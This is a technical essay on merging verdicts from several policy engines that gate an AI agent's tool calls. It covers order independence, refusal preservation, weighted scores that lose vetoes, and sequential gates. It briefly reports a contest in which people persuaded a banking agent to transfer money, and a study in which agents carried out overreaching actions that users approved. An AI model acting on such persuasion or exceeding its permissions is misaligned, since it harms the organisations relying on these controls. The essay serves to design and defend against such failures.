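# Combining several authorisation policies over an AI agent's actions so that their order does not matter

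## Why one agent action meets several policies, and why their order can matter

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions that other software carries out, such as querying a database, sending an email or placing an order. Organisations that run agents often check each proposed action against rules before it takes effect. These rules tend to come from several sources, with one set covering who may use which system, another covering spending and a third covering personal data. Each set can give a different answer, so someone has to decide how to combine the answers into one. That choice determines whether the result depends on the order of the checks, and whether an action can go ahead even though one check refused it.

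### From proposal to execution

The model acts on the purchasing system only through a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and fills in its parameters, which the program around the model then executes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, as any request that comes through a model and causes an outside system to read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. This covers both a harmless lookup and a bank transfer. In the paper's account, the model only proposes the call, and the surrounding system must decide whether to allow it.

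*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent framework intercepts a tool call, checks it against the rules, and runs the tool only if the rules permit it. Because the interception happens outside the model, an attacker who persuades the model to request a transfer must still get past the rules. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, offers a public contest as evidence. Participants tried to persuade a banking agent to move money; 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy, and none of 879 succeeded under a restrictive one. The restrictive policy granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, so the contest cannot show how well a realistic policy separates good payments from bad. It does support the narrower claim that persuading the model did not change the rules' decision.

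Authorisation standards separate deciding whether to allow an action from enforcing that decision. The standards body OASIS defines the usual terms in its *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). A *policy decision point* evaluates the rules and returns a decision, while a *policy enforcement point* requests that decision and acts on it. Only the enforcement point can stop an action, and it can do so without understanding the rules. *Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, builds on this division. It specifies the messages the two components exchange but leaves the policy language open, so an enforcement point can query an engine without knowing how it works. OpenID Foundation members approved the specification by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

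A *policy engine* is a component that reads a proposed action and returns a *verdict* on it under its own rules. It becomes a *gate* when engineers place it so that the action cannot run unless the system takes that verdict into account, so an engine that only logs its verdicts is not a gate.

A policy engine can allow an action, deny it, or *escalate* it, which means holding it until a person or another authority decides. Products also call this ask or review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says this third verdict distinguishes control over actions from control over access, since an order can be lawful and still large enough that a human should see it. An engine can also *abstain*, neither allowing nor denying the action, when its rules do not apply. For example, a data-protection engine abstains on an order that contains no personal data.

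Some interfaces cannot express all four. In the specification by Gazitt and colleagues, the decision is either true or false, so a demand for stronger authentication is returned as "false" with an explanation. An enforcement point that ignores the explanation would treat the demand as a flat refusal.

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the steps for a single decision. The enforcement point intercepts the call, the decision point evaluates the policy, and the system logs the result. A denial returns an error, and a request for approval waits for a person. The tool runs only after these steps, possibly with cleaned-up arguments. This process raises no question of order as long as one engine holds all the rules.

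### Why the rules do not live in one engine

The most obvious reason one action meets several policies is that different parties own them. OASIS describes a large enterprise in which the information systems, human resources, legal and finance departments may each manage elements of the security policy. OASIS's draft successor standard, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps that passage unchanged. Some owners can also be outside the company. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes checking every action against three sources of authority: the access that somebody delegated to the agent, behavioural rules that the agent's owner signed, and a contract describing what the action does on the site where the agent is working.

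Keeping policies separate is sometimes a safeguard. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the owner of a data source sets the most that any agent may obtain from it, and a separate policy for each agent can only restrict this further. If one file held both policies, whoever configured the agent could loosen the data owner's limits as well as their own.

The rules also take different forms. Uchibeke restricts rules to comparing numbers and testing whether a value belongs to a list, which makes them easy to audit and guarantees that evaluation finishes. He contrasts this with PCAS, whose rule language derives from Datalog, a logic language in which rules can build on one another recursively and so express more complex conditions. Surapani and colleagues review the classical ways of writing access rules (by role, by attribute, by relationship and others), find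 that none fits agents on its own, and conclude that authorisation for agents will be a hybrid. That seems right even for ordinary purchasing. Who may create an order usually depends on role, how much they may spend depends on a numeric limit, and whether a supplier is acceptable depends on a record in another database.

Those facts also change at different speeds. An employee's role may stay the same for years, while a supplier's status changes on the day somebody finishes the paperwork, and the remaining budget changes with every purchase. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) models an agent that replenishes stock under separate gates for authority, resources and evidence, where the resource gate's budget falls as actions execute. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses as its motivating case an audit agent that also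 needs several checks. The agent reads invoices and compares them with purchase orders. Before it acts, the system has to determine which invoices the user may see, whether a database query is read-only, and whether a high-value exception needs a person's approval.

An action may also meet several policies because they can be enforced in different places. Surapani and colleagues list six places for an enforcement point, from a guard next to the model, through wrappers and gateways around the tool, to the service that performs the operation. A check closer to the resource has more power to block an action but less information about the task. The researchers recommend using several layers together. The order of the checks then depends on how the software routes the call, and nobody may have chosen that order as policy.

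According to OASIS, when an enterprise configures each enforcement point independently, changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and getting a consolidated view of the safeguards is virtually impossible. OASIS proposed a common policy language to solve this. Where policy engines keep their own languages and owners, they have almost nothing in common except their verdicts, so a system has to combine those.

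### One purchase, three verdicts

Suppose a purchasing agent proposes to buy 400 units at €20 each, €8,000 in total, from a supplier the company has not used before. Three policy engines evaluate the proposed purchase.

- The access engine allows it, because the agent's role includes creating purchase orders.
- The spending engine escalates it, because the total exceeds €5,000.
- The supplier engine denies it, because nobody has verified the supplier.

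All three are correct under their own rules. (The owner chooses what exceeding a limit triggers. The sample credential in Uchibeke's paper also has a limit of 5,000 per transaction, in dollars, but exceeding it leads to denial.) The engines can run in six orders, and the table gives the outcome under two simple ways of chaining them.

| Order of the engines | The first answer decides | An allow passes the order on; anything else stops the chain |
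|---|---|---|
| access, spending, supplier | allow | escalate |
| access, supplier, spending | allow | deny |
| spending, access, supplier | escalate | escalate |
| spending, supplier, access | escalate | escalate |
| supplier, access, spending | deny | deny |
| supplier, spending, access | deny | deny |

If the first answer is final, the six orders give three different outcomes, each from two of the orders. The purchase, the supplier and the rules are the same in every row. In the top two rows, the company buys €8,000 of goods from an unverified supplier, and neither the spending engine nor the supplier engine has run.

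In many rule lists, the first rule or policy that applies to the request decides, a method OASIS calls *first-applicable*. Abstentions are skipped, and everything after the first real answer is ignored. This is a sensible way to write exceptions in a single list with one author. *MetaPermit* (2026) relies on an ordered policy of this sort, in which a rule comparing a call's inputs with the user's request applies only after earlier rules have established that the request is clear and the tool is suitable. The author of such a list can see which later rules each rule hides, but three departments that each contribute an entry cannot. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime that assembles an agent's policy from safety checks, restrictions on the current run, user or host rules, and defaults, warns of the same danger when it says that broader allow rules should not "shadow" task-specific restrictions.

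The table's last column is closer to what a careful engineer would write, because the purchase never goes through on the access engine's permission alone. But in three of the six rows, the spending engine runs before the supplier engine, the chain stops there, and a manager is asked to approve the €8,000. If the manager approves and the system treats that approval as final, the goods still come from the unverified supplier. Kaul and colleagues explicitly rule this out. In their design, an approval satisfies the requirement for a review but cannot permit an action that the delegated authorisation has blocked.

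Stopping early saves work, which is presumably why people build chains. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a remote decision, excluding the network trip from the client. Once one engine has refused, consulting the others can seem pointless.

### Two properties that are easy to confuse

A way of combining verdicts has *order independence* if the combined verdict does not depend on the order in which the engines run or the order in which their verdicts are merged. It has *refusal preservation* if the combined verdict is "deny" whenever any engine denies.

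A familiar rule with both properties is to rank the verdicts from most to least permissive (allow, escalate, deny) and take the strictest one that any engine returned. The example then ends in deny in all six orders. When the only verdicts are allow and deny, OASIS calls this rule *deny-overrides*, and a single deny decides the result whatever the other engines return. The two properties are easy to confuse because this rule has both.

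Either can hold without the other. OASIS also defines *permit-overrides*, under which a single permit decides the result. Applied to the purchase, it gives allow in every order, because the access engine always allows, and so the supplier engine's refusal is always overridden.

Conversely, a rule can preserve every refusal and still depend on order. One such rule returns deny if any engine denies, and otherwise returns the first answer. Once the company verifies the supplier, the supplier engine allows the purchase, but the spending engine still escalates it. The two orders that begin with the spending engine send the purchase to a manager, and the other four allow it without a manager seeing it. Designers therefore have to check both properties.

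Neither property makes the verdicts correct. If the supplier engine reads an outdated list, a merge that preserves refusals will pass on its mistaken deny. Both definitions also assume that every engine evaluates the same action. Besanson studies gates that can change the action. For instance, a gate may replace a faulty unit cost, which changes the order value that the authority gate evaluates. Verdicts are harder to compare when they apply to different versions of a purchase.

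### The order of engines and the order of actions

In work on agent security, "order" can also mean the sequence in which an agent performs several actions. With the supplier now verified, suppose the agent splits the purchase into two purchases of 200 units, at €4,000 each. A spending engine that checks each purchase separately allows both, and the company has spent €8,000 without a manager seeing it. Changing the order of the engines or the rule for merging their verdicts would not prevent this, because no engine flagged either purchase. Uchibeke acknowledges this limitation in his own system, which evaluates each call independently, and a draft of its next version keeps running totals to catch such splits.

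Surapani and colleagues give a case that involves no limit on amounts, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. Each step may be permitted on its own. In the experiments in *ToolGuardian* (2026), once the relevant facts were available, combinations of individually plausible actions were harder to check than single calls. One response is for the engine to check each proposed action against a history of earlier steps. The monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does this by recording messages, tool calls and results, and how each led to the next. Tripathi and colleagues go further and treat security as a property of the whole path of actions.

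An engine with a memory still returns a verdict on the current action, and that verdict must be combined with the others. Engine order therefore remains a well-defined question as long as the history and budgets do not change while the engines evaluate the action. Besanson limits the question in this way, asking whether each action satisfies every gate on the state in force when it runs and leaving aside the order of actions. The order of engines and the order of actions interact when engines share something that changes, such as a budget from which several agents are spending at once.

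### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof about a merge rule can cover every combination of verdicts and any number of engines, provided the real engines behave as the definitions assume. Checking the proof by computer makes errors of reasoning much less likely, but the proof still covers only the verified model or code, which may not include the program that calls that code.

Simulation is good at showing that a failure can happen and how, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens. Besanson presents his artifact as a demonstration of mechanisms and makes no claim about how common the failures are in production. To estimate frequencies, one needs to measure checks running together, counting both the harmful actions they catch and the legitimate ones they wrongly refuse, for the attacks and tasks in the test. Documentation of deployed systems shows which rule a vendor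 says its product follows when verdicts conflict. Only a test of a particular installation can establish whether it follows that rule with its own configuration and timeouts.

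## Theory: which rules for merging verdicts are order-independent

A merge operator turns several verdicts into one. The simplest kind merges two verdicts at a time, so a designer can write it out as a small table with a merged verdict for every pair. A system with more engines uses the table repeatedly, merging the first two verdicts, then merging the result with the third, and so on. The table alone then determines whether the order of the engines can affect the final verdict, so the designer can check this without knowing the engines' own rules. This check works only if every engine returns a verdict on the same action, so abstentions, errors and gates that rewrite the action need separate treatment.

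### Three laws for a merge

Write x ⊕ y for the verdict that comes from merging x with y. Three laws matter here.

- *Commutative*: x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x. Merging allow with deny gives the same verdict as merging deny with allow.
- *Associative*: (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z). Merging allow with escalate and then adding deny gives the same verdict as merging escalate with deny and then adding allow in front.
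- *Idempotent*: x ⊕ x = x. Two escalations merge into an escalation.

Associativity is the least obvious of these properties, and a table can lack it even though every entry looks sensible. Suppose a company decides that deny outweighs allow, that escalate outweighs deny (a person should have the last word), and that allow outweighs escalate (the access engine allows only what managers approved in advance). This table is commutative and idempotent, but the outcome can depend on which two verdicts the system merges first. The access engine allows the €8,000 purchase, the spending engine escalates it and the supplier engine denies it. Merging access with spending gives allow, and adding supplier changes that to deny. Merging spending with supplier gives escalate, and adding access changes that to allow. Merging access with supplier gives deny, and adding spending changes that to escalate.

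If a merge rule is associative, commutative and idempotent, its result depends only on which distinct verdicts the engines returned. Associativity means that the grouping of verdicts doesn't matter. Commutativity allows neighbouring verdicts to be swapped, and repeated swaps can produce any order. Equal verdicts can therefore be placed next to each other, where idempotence reduces them to one. As a result, two servers can each merge half of the verdicts and then merge their results, and registering an engine twice doesn't change the outcome.

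The first two laws, commutativity and associativity, are enough to make the result independent of order and grouping. For a pairwise merge, they are also necessary. If merging three verdicts from left to right gives the same result in every order, then (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = (y ⊕ z) ⊕ x. By commutativity, the right-hand side equals x ⊕ (y ⊕ z), so the merge is associative.

Idempotence keeps duplicate policies from changing the verdict. *Access Control Policy Combining* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes a deliberately unusual rule that lacks this property, which permits a request when an odd number of policies permit it. The order of the policies makes no difference, but adding a second copy of a permitting policy cancels the permission.

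### The ranking behind the laws

Any operator that obeys the three laws defines a ranking of the verdicts. In this ranking, x ≤ y means that x ⊕ y = y, so merging x into y leaves y unchanged. Idempotence gives x ≤ x. Commutativity prevents two different verdicts from each ranking above the other. Associativity makes the ranking transitive, because if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = y ⊕ z = z, so x ≤ z.

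The merged verdict x ⊕ y ranks at least as high as both x and y, because merging either of them in again changes nothing. It is also the lowest verdict that does so. If z ranks at least as high as both x and y, then (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = x ⊕ z = z, so z ranks at least as high as x ⊕ y. The merge is therefore the *join* of the ranking, and the verdicts form a join semilattice. Conversely, if every two verdicts in a ranking have a join, merging by join obeys all three laws. A designer can therefore have departments decide which verdicts are stricter and derive the merge table from that ranking.

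Besanson uses this structure for five responses, which he ranks from admit through substitute, degrade and escalate to block. The merged response is the strictest one returned by any gate. He proves that the order of the gates does not matter, because the maximum of a ranked list does not depend on order or repetition. He also shows that adding a gate never makes the result more permissive, since adding an item to a list cannot lower its maximum. He presents the ranking as his own system's policy, and allows that other systems might use an ordering in which some responses are not comparable. The join of two such responses can be a third that is stricter than both.

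The three laws can hold whether allow or deny is at the top of the ranking. Permit-overrides, for example, puts allow at the top and obeys all three. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, ranks whole policies by permissiveness, and the join of two policies allows an action if either of them does. Inside a single *Tether* policy, however, one matching deny rule overrides the allow rules. A reader therefore cannot tell whether refusals survive from the description "combines policies by join" alone. Refusal preservation is the extra requirement that deny be at the top, so that x ⊕ deny = deny for every x.

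Several designs for agents meet this requirement. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) ranks allow below restrict and restrict below deny. It rejects sets of tools whose policies contradict each other, then takes the maximum over all the tools in a chain. Kaul and colleagues likewise apply the most restrictive of three outcomes. Tripathi and colleagues derive the three laws for a bundle of permissions, budgets and duties by checking each component.

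Sorting rules before use also makes their written order irrelevant. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* relies on the three laws for caps, where the smaller one applies, and for lists of permitted items, where their intersection applies. Rules that edit text do not always obey these laws, so the system puts them into a standard form and runs them in a fixed sequence. Sorting would also make written order irrelevant for first-applicable. In both cases, the outcome still depends on a sequence that somebody has to choose.

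### How much choice the laws leave

With only allow and deny as verdicts, the merge table has four cells. Idempotence fills two of them, because two allows must give allow and two denies must give deny. Commutativity makes the other two, allow ⊕ deny and deny ⊕ allow, equal. The only commutative and idempotent operators are therefore deny-overrides, which puts deny in both of those cells, and permit-overrides, which puts allow in both. Both operators are also associative, but only deny-overrides satisfies refusal preservation.

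Dropping the commutativity requirement adds only two more rules, one in which the first verdict wins and one in which the last does. There are therefore four rules for merging two-valued verdicts in pairs that return the shared verdict whenever two engines agree.

Adding escalate makes the space much larger. There are nine cells with three possible entries each, which gives 19,683 tables. Commutativity and idempotence reduce these to 27, and only nine of the 27 are associative. (The company's table with its circular preferences is one of the 18 that are not.) Now require that deny absorb everything. This fixes deny against allow and deny against escalate, and the only open question is what happens when one engine allows and another escalates. Each of the three possible answers gives a working operator:

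- **escalate**: the strictest verdict wins;
- **allow**: an allow cancels another engine's request for review;
- **deny**: a disagreement about whether to review the action counts as a refusal.

All three rules are order-independent and preserve refusals, so with three verdicts these two properties no longer determine the rule. If the company verifies its supplier and an allow cancels an escalation, the €8,000 purchase goes through without a manager seeing it, whatever the order of the engines.

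A further condition, that allow changes nothing (x ⊕ allow = x for every x), excludes this. Then allow ⊕ escalate must be escalate, and only the strictest-verdict rule remains. The condition treats an allow as the absence of an objection. That seems right when engines have separate responsibilities, because the access engine's allow contains no information about spending limits. A company might object that some of its allows record a manager's earlier approval. In that case, the spending engine could read the approval and return allow itself, so the owner of the limit still decides and the merge rule does not change.

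### What access-control research had already found

In *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies*, Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati (2000) proposed an algebra for combining separately owned policies. In this algebra, a policy is the set of accesses it permits, each written as a subject, an object and an action. The union of two policies permits whatever either permits, and the intersection permits only what both permit. Both operations obey the three laws, because union and intersection of sets do. If everything outside the set counts as refused, intersection corresponds to deny-overrides and union to permit-overrides. The algebra also includes subtraction, which removes one policy's accesses from another's and so depends on which policy comes first. The journal version, *An algebra for composing access control policies* (2002), also compares the algebra's expressive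 power with that of first-order logic.

Bonatti and colleagues use a hospital example to show what can go wrong when a system mixes union and intersection. Nobody may have access to experimental cancer treatments without approval from the clinical trials office, so the oncology division intersects its treatment policy with the office's approvals. It then takes the union of the result with a separate policy for the cancer register. They prove that the approval requirement holds whatever the individual policies contain, provided that the register policy applies only to the register. Without that limit, the register policy can grant access to the treatments directly, and the union will include that access even if the office hasn't approved it.

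An intersection preserved the office's refusal, but a union further up discarded it, so refusal preservation has to hold at every level of a nested policy. Mixing intersection and union also breaks order independence, even though each operation is order-independent on its own. If only policy C permits an action, then (A ∩ B) ∪ C permits it but A ∩ (B ∪ C) does not.

Merging verdicts also works only if the verdicts contain everything the merge needs. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, call this property *independent composition*, meaning that the whole policy's decision depends only on the request and on what each part decides about it in isolation. Some logic-based languages lack the property. In one of the paper's examples, one rule lets students read a log and another lets non-students read it. A request from Bob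 that does not mention whether he is a student triggers neither rule alone, but together the rules imply that he may read the log, an inference that no table of their separate verdicts can reproduce. Independent composition does not guarantee order independence, because deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable all have the property, yet the result of first-applicable depends on the order of the rules.

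Tschantz and Krishnamurthi also define a combination as *monotonic* if adding a policy can never change a grant into a refusal. Permit-overrides is monotonic in this sense, but deny-overrides is not. They cared about this property because it makes policies easier to reason about. Under deny-overrides, the apparent decision can switch back and forth as one reads down the list. They did not claim that every language should be monotonic. For gates on an agent's actions, one usually wants the reverse guarantee, that adding a gate never makes the outcome more permissive, which is Besanson's result. Kaul and colleagues also use "monotonic" for invariants in this stricter direction, so readers need to check which direction a claim of monotonicity refers to.

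The formal definition of order independence in this literature comes from Li and colleagues, who call a combining rule *order-insensitive* if any two lists containing the same verdicts the same number of times produce the same result. They describe two ways to specify a rule. One is to apply a pairwise table repeatedly along the list, as above. The other is to state conditions on the number of verdicts of each kind, such as "more than half permit".

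Pairwise merges and conditions on counts cover different rules. A pairwise merge carries forward only its running result, which has four possible values in this setting, so it cannot keep a count. It therefore cannot express a majority, or even "at least two policies permit". Conditions on counts can express both. Because counts do not depend on the order of the policies, any rule specified by them is order-independent, and they cannot express first-applicable, which depends on order.

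The table compares five common rules. The last column covers grouping, which matters when each department merges its own engines' verdicts before passing on the result.

| Rule | Order independence | Refusal preservation | Can groups merge their verdicts first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | yes | yes | yes |
| Permit-overrides | yes | no | yes |
| Majority of all verdicts | yes | no | no |
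| First-applicable | no | no | yes, if the groups keep the order |
| Any deny decides, and the first denying engine sets the kind of refusal | no | yes | yes, if the groups keep the order |

The rule in the last row is easy to write by accident. Suppose the supplier engine's deny lets the agent try again with another supplier, while the access engine's deny suspends the agent. If both engines deny, the purchase fails in every order, but what happens to the agent next depends on which engine ran first. A designer can fix this by ranking the kinds of refusal or by returning all of them. Returning all of them works because set union obeys the three laws. Besanson's system does something similar when several gates share the strictest response, and records the tie.

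### Counting verdicts

A majority vote permits the purchase from the unverified supplier whenever the other two engines allow it. Even a rule that requires more than two thirds of the engines to permit would overrule one deny among ten. Li and colleagues also describe *strong consensus*, which permits only if every policy permits and denies only if every policy denies, so one deny among several permits produces a "conflict". A conflict never directly permits the action, but it is no longer a deny, and an enforcement point that permits whatever it cannot classify would let the action run.

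Majority votes can also give a different result when organisations nest them. Suppose nine engines are split into three departments of three, where each department reports its own majority and the majority of departments decides. In two departments, two engines allow the action and one denies it, so both report allow. All three engines in the third department deny it. The final result is allow, by two departments to one, although only four of the nine engines allowed the action. A single vote of all nine would have refused it, as would grouping the same verdicts with three of the allows in one department and the fourth in another. Each further level of nesting lowers the minimum share of allows needed. With three levels and 27 engines, the minimum is eight allows.

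Averaging in pairs has a similar defect. Suppose a score of 1 means a serious problem and 0 means none, and the supplier engine returns 1 while the other two return 0. The ordinary average is one third in any order. A system that keeps a running result and averages it with each new score gets 0.5 if the supplier engine runs last and 0.25 if it runs first or second. With a refusal threshold of 0.4, it stops the purchase in two of the six orders. Averaging two numbers is commutative and idempotent, so a quick test with two engines would not reveal the defect. Order matters with three engines because the operation is not associative, and the last engine always receives half the total weight.

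### When a weighted score loses a veto

A weighted score avoids the problem with running averages by adding all the weighted scores at once. Each engine i returns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 is a veto, and has a weight wᵢ ≥ 0. The action goes ahead if the total w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … reaches a threshold τ > 0. The total is the same in any order, so the rule is order-independent. Whether the rule preserves refusals depends on the threshold, and Besanson gives the exact condition.

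Let L\* be the largest total that the engines can reach while one of them scores zero. The total is L\* when the engine with the smallest weight vetoes the action and all the others give the maximum score, so L\* equals the sum of all weights minus the smallest. A vetoed action can get through exactly when the threshold τ is at most L\*. If τ ≤ L\*, the case just described reaches the threshold. If τ > L\*, no total that includes a zero score can reach it, because L\* is the largest such total.

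If three engines each have a weight of 1/3, L\* is two thirds. With a threshold of 0.5, an action that the access and spending engines fully support and the supplier engine vetoes scores 0.67 and goes ahead. A threshold of 0.7 blocks it and every other vetoed action. Unequal weights make the condition harder to meet; with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold has to exceed 0.9. An engine with weight zero has no veto at any threshold that an action could reach.

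Even the threshold of 0.7 enforces only outright denials. In Besanson's scoring, admit counts 1, substitute 0.75, degrade 0.5, escalate 0.25 and block 0. Two admits and an escalation average 0.75, so the action runs without the review that one gate required. Three degrades, each of which permits a reduced form of the action, average 0.5 and fail. To reproduce the strictest-verdict rule, an equal-weight threshold would have to be above 0.75 to stop the escalation and no higher than 0.5 to pass the degrades. Unequal weights only widen that gap, so with these scores no choice of three weights and a threshold can reproduce the rule.

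Besanson also checked the failure exhaustively on a grid of 66 sets of weights and four thresholds. Three gates with five responses each can produce 125 combinations, of which 98 contain at least one escalate or block and should be held. The worst result on the grid was to admit 48 of the 98. One setting that does this puts all the weight on a single gate with a threshold of 0.5, which ignores the other two gates and is unlikely to be used in practice. Equal weights at the same threshold do almost as badly. They admit the 72 combinations whose scores average at least 0.5, and 45 of these should have been held. These are counts of possible combinations and do not predict how often each would occur.

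In an earlier draft of the paper, Besanson claimed more broadly that any rule whose score rises with every engine's score will admit some vetoed action, provided it admits anything at all. An independent reviewer refuted this with a rule that adds three scores and has a threshold of 2.5. Full marks total 3 and pass, but a single zero limits the total to 2, so the rule never admits a vetoed action. Besanson replaced the claim with the condition on L\*, which classifies the reviewer's example correctly.

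The paper marks the general result, for any number of engines, as "pending-human-review". Its computer check covers only three gates, where all 1,064 cases agreed with the condition. An earlier version of the check found 25 disagreements in 800 random trials, all because it counted escalations as vetoes although they score 0.25. The cautious label is reasonable procedure, but the argument is elementary and, apart from minor details, little in it could fail.

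### The same condition for risk scores

Many systems score risk instead of approval, and refuse an action once the weighted sum of its warning signals reaches τ. A single warning stops the action only if its own weight is at least τ, so every warning has a veto only if τ is no larger than the smallest weight. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proves that a weighted sum agrees with a strict conjunction of gates on every case exactly when this condition holds. The proof assumes positive weights, signals that are either on or off, the same detectors behind both rules, and, for each signal, at least one case in which it fires alone. Subtracting the risk total from the sum of the weights turns this simpler condition into Besanson's.

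Zabolotnii took his example configuration from a vendor's introductory documentation. Its weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and its threshold is 0.6, so no single warning can reach the threshold. In the vendor's example, a message that is 85% likely to be requesting credentials scores 0.38 on that signal and is not quarantined. Another guide from the same vendor sets a separate threshold for each hazard, so practitioners know the alternative but apply it inconsistently.

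Zabolotnii then tested both rules on file changes proposed by a coding agent. The corpus had 87 faulty changes and 87 matched harmless ones, all constructed for the test. At the vendor's settings, the weighted score admitted 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked and all 24 that should have gone to a reviewer. The seven it caught had triggered two warnings at once. The conjunction admitted none of the 87, but only after he had repaired a detector on the same corpus. Before the repair, the conjunction missed seven of the changes that needed review.

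The difference disappeared with better settings. Of 114 combinations of weights and threshold, 30 matched the conjunction on every case, including the two harmless changes it mistakenly refused. In those 30, any single warning is enough to refuse, so the weights no longer affect the decision. The resulting rule is deny-overrides with extra parameters, and a later change to one of them could silently remove an engine's veto.

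A further corpus shows that the choice of merge rule can accomplish little by itself. A model from another vendor wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates' code, and the conjunction and the well-tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 faulty changes. Some of the 35 were artefacts of the test or outside what the detectors were meant to cover, but 16 of the remaining 62 faulty changes were plain misses, in which no detector fired and the merge rule had no refusal to preserve. Both corpora are synthetic and come from a single domain, and the original gate code is not public, so these counts are more useful for illustrating the algebra than for estimating rates in practice.

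### Where scores belong

Besanson distinguishes hard requirements from preferences. Each gate defines a set of acceptable actions, and an action must belong to every set. A weighted sum is still a sensible way to choose among the actions that do. Zabolotnii makes a related point from decision research, where letting a strength offset a weakness expresses a preference. When the attributes are safety conditions, the same arithmetic lets a satisfied condition offset a violated one.

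Voting can also be reasonable inside a single engine. Three detectors that estimate the same fact, such as whether a document contains personal data, will sometimes be wrong, and their majority may be more accurate than any one of them. The detectors have no authority, so outvoting one overrides nobody's policy. The data-protection engine can count their votes however its owner likes and return one verdict, which the merge treats as binding. Mistaken refusals should also be reduced inside the engine, since the merge cannot filter them out.

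Suppose three verified suppliers can each deliver the purchasing agent's 400 units, and every engine allows all three orders. The agent can score the orders on price, delivery time and reliability, and a fast delivery may well make up for a higher price. The agent leaves an order from the unverified supplier out of the comparison, however cheap it is.

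## Theory: when a sequence of checks gives the same answer as a merge

A merge operator needs a verdict from every engine, but many systems run the engines as a sequence of gates and stop at the first decisive verdict. Such a sequence can give the same result as deny-overrides whatever order the gates run in, depending on what the gates can read, what they can change and which verdicts can stop the sequence.

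### Four conditions and a short proof

Suppose that a sequence of gates meets these conditions:

- Every gate judges the same frozen request, which means the same action, the same parameters and the same surrounding facts, such as the supplier's status and the remaining budget.
- No gate has side effects, so running one changes nothing that another gate or a later request depends on.
- No gate takes earlier verdicts into account.
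- Only a deny can end the sequence early, and the action cannot run until every gate has returned a verdict.

The sequence then denies the action exactly when at least one gate denies it, whatever the order.

Under the first three conditions, each gate returns the same verdict on the request wherever it stands in the sequence. If at least one gate's verdict is deny, the sequence reaches the earliest such gate, because only a deny can end the sequence early and no gate before it denies. The sequence then ends in a denial. If no gate's verdict is deny, every gate runs and the sequence doesn't return a denial. The outcome is therefore a denial if and only if some gate's verdict is deny, regardless of the order of the gates.

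To handle escalations, the sequence must also record each one and continue to the next gate. If no gate denies and at least one escalates, the action waits for a person. If every gate allows the action, it runs. This gives the same result as the strictest-verdict merge.

Logicians have studied the two-valued case as short-circuit evaluation, in which a program computing "A and B" skips B if A is false. According to *Short-circuit logic* (2010), this gives ordinary propositional logic, in which "A and B" equals "B and A", as long as evaluating a statement has no side effects. *Propositional logic with short-circuit evaluation* (2018) explains that once side effects are possible, which logical laws still hold depends on the kind of side effect.

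*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and an application's tools. The gateway should check the caller's credential, network address, rate limit, granted permissions, policy constraints and organisational boundary, in that order, which the paper calls "not cosmetic". But the paper's formula for allowing a request joins the six checks with a logical "and", so under the four conditions every order gives the same verdict. The order still determines which failed check supplies the reason code.

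Order can also matter in two ways that the formula does not show. The later checks need the identity that the credential check establishes. A rate limiter has the side effect of counting requests, so if it runs before the permission check, calls that the permission check refuses still count towards the limit.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

If an allow can end the sequence, the access engine's allow completes the purchase before the supplier engine has run. Priority lists can cause the same failure less visibly. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), several tool-approval policies can match one call, but only the one with the highest priority applies. If that policy approves the call automatically, a lower-priority policy that requires a person's explicit approval has no effect.

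An early escalation is harder to spot, because the action does stop. As with the €8,000 order, the system may then treat the manager's approval as final. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes an approval workflow in which "Approved" leads to "Continue Execution". That is harmless if the supplier engine has already run. If it hasn't, the system goes ahead without checking the supplier, even though the manager approved only the spending.

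The manager may not notice the problem unprompted, either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) included a condition in which users had written standing rules for their agents. Those agents carried out 148 overreaching actions, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted. The approvals broke no rule, since the rules required the agents to ask. One experiment can't establish how managers would behave, but it is a reason not to rely on approval as a substitute for a deny rule that nobody checked.

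The fix is to evaluate the action again after the approval. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval changes the recorded state but does not authorise execution, and the system then runs the same evaluation again. The spending engine now finds the approval and allows the purchase, but the supplier engine still denies it.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language with a similar rule, under which approving a confidential report does not permit sending it if only public data may leave. Its monitor also shows that stopping at an escalation can be safe. The monitor returns "pause" when a call is waiting for a requirement to be met, before it reaches several checks that could deny the call. A call that would fail one of those checks is therefore paused when it should be denied. It still cannot run, because a call runs only if it is allowed after all the checks, but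 somebody may waste effort satisfying a requirement for a call that will fail anyway.

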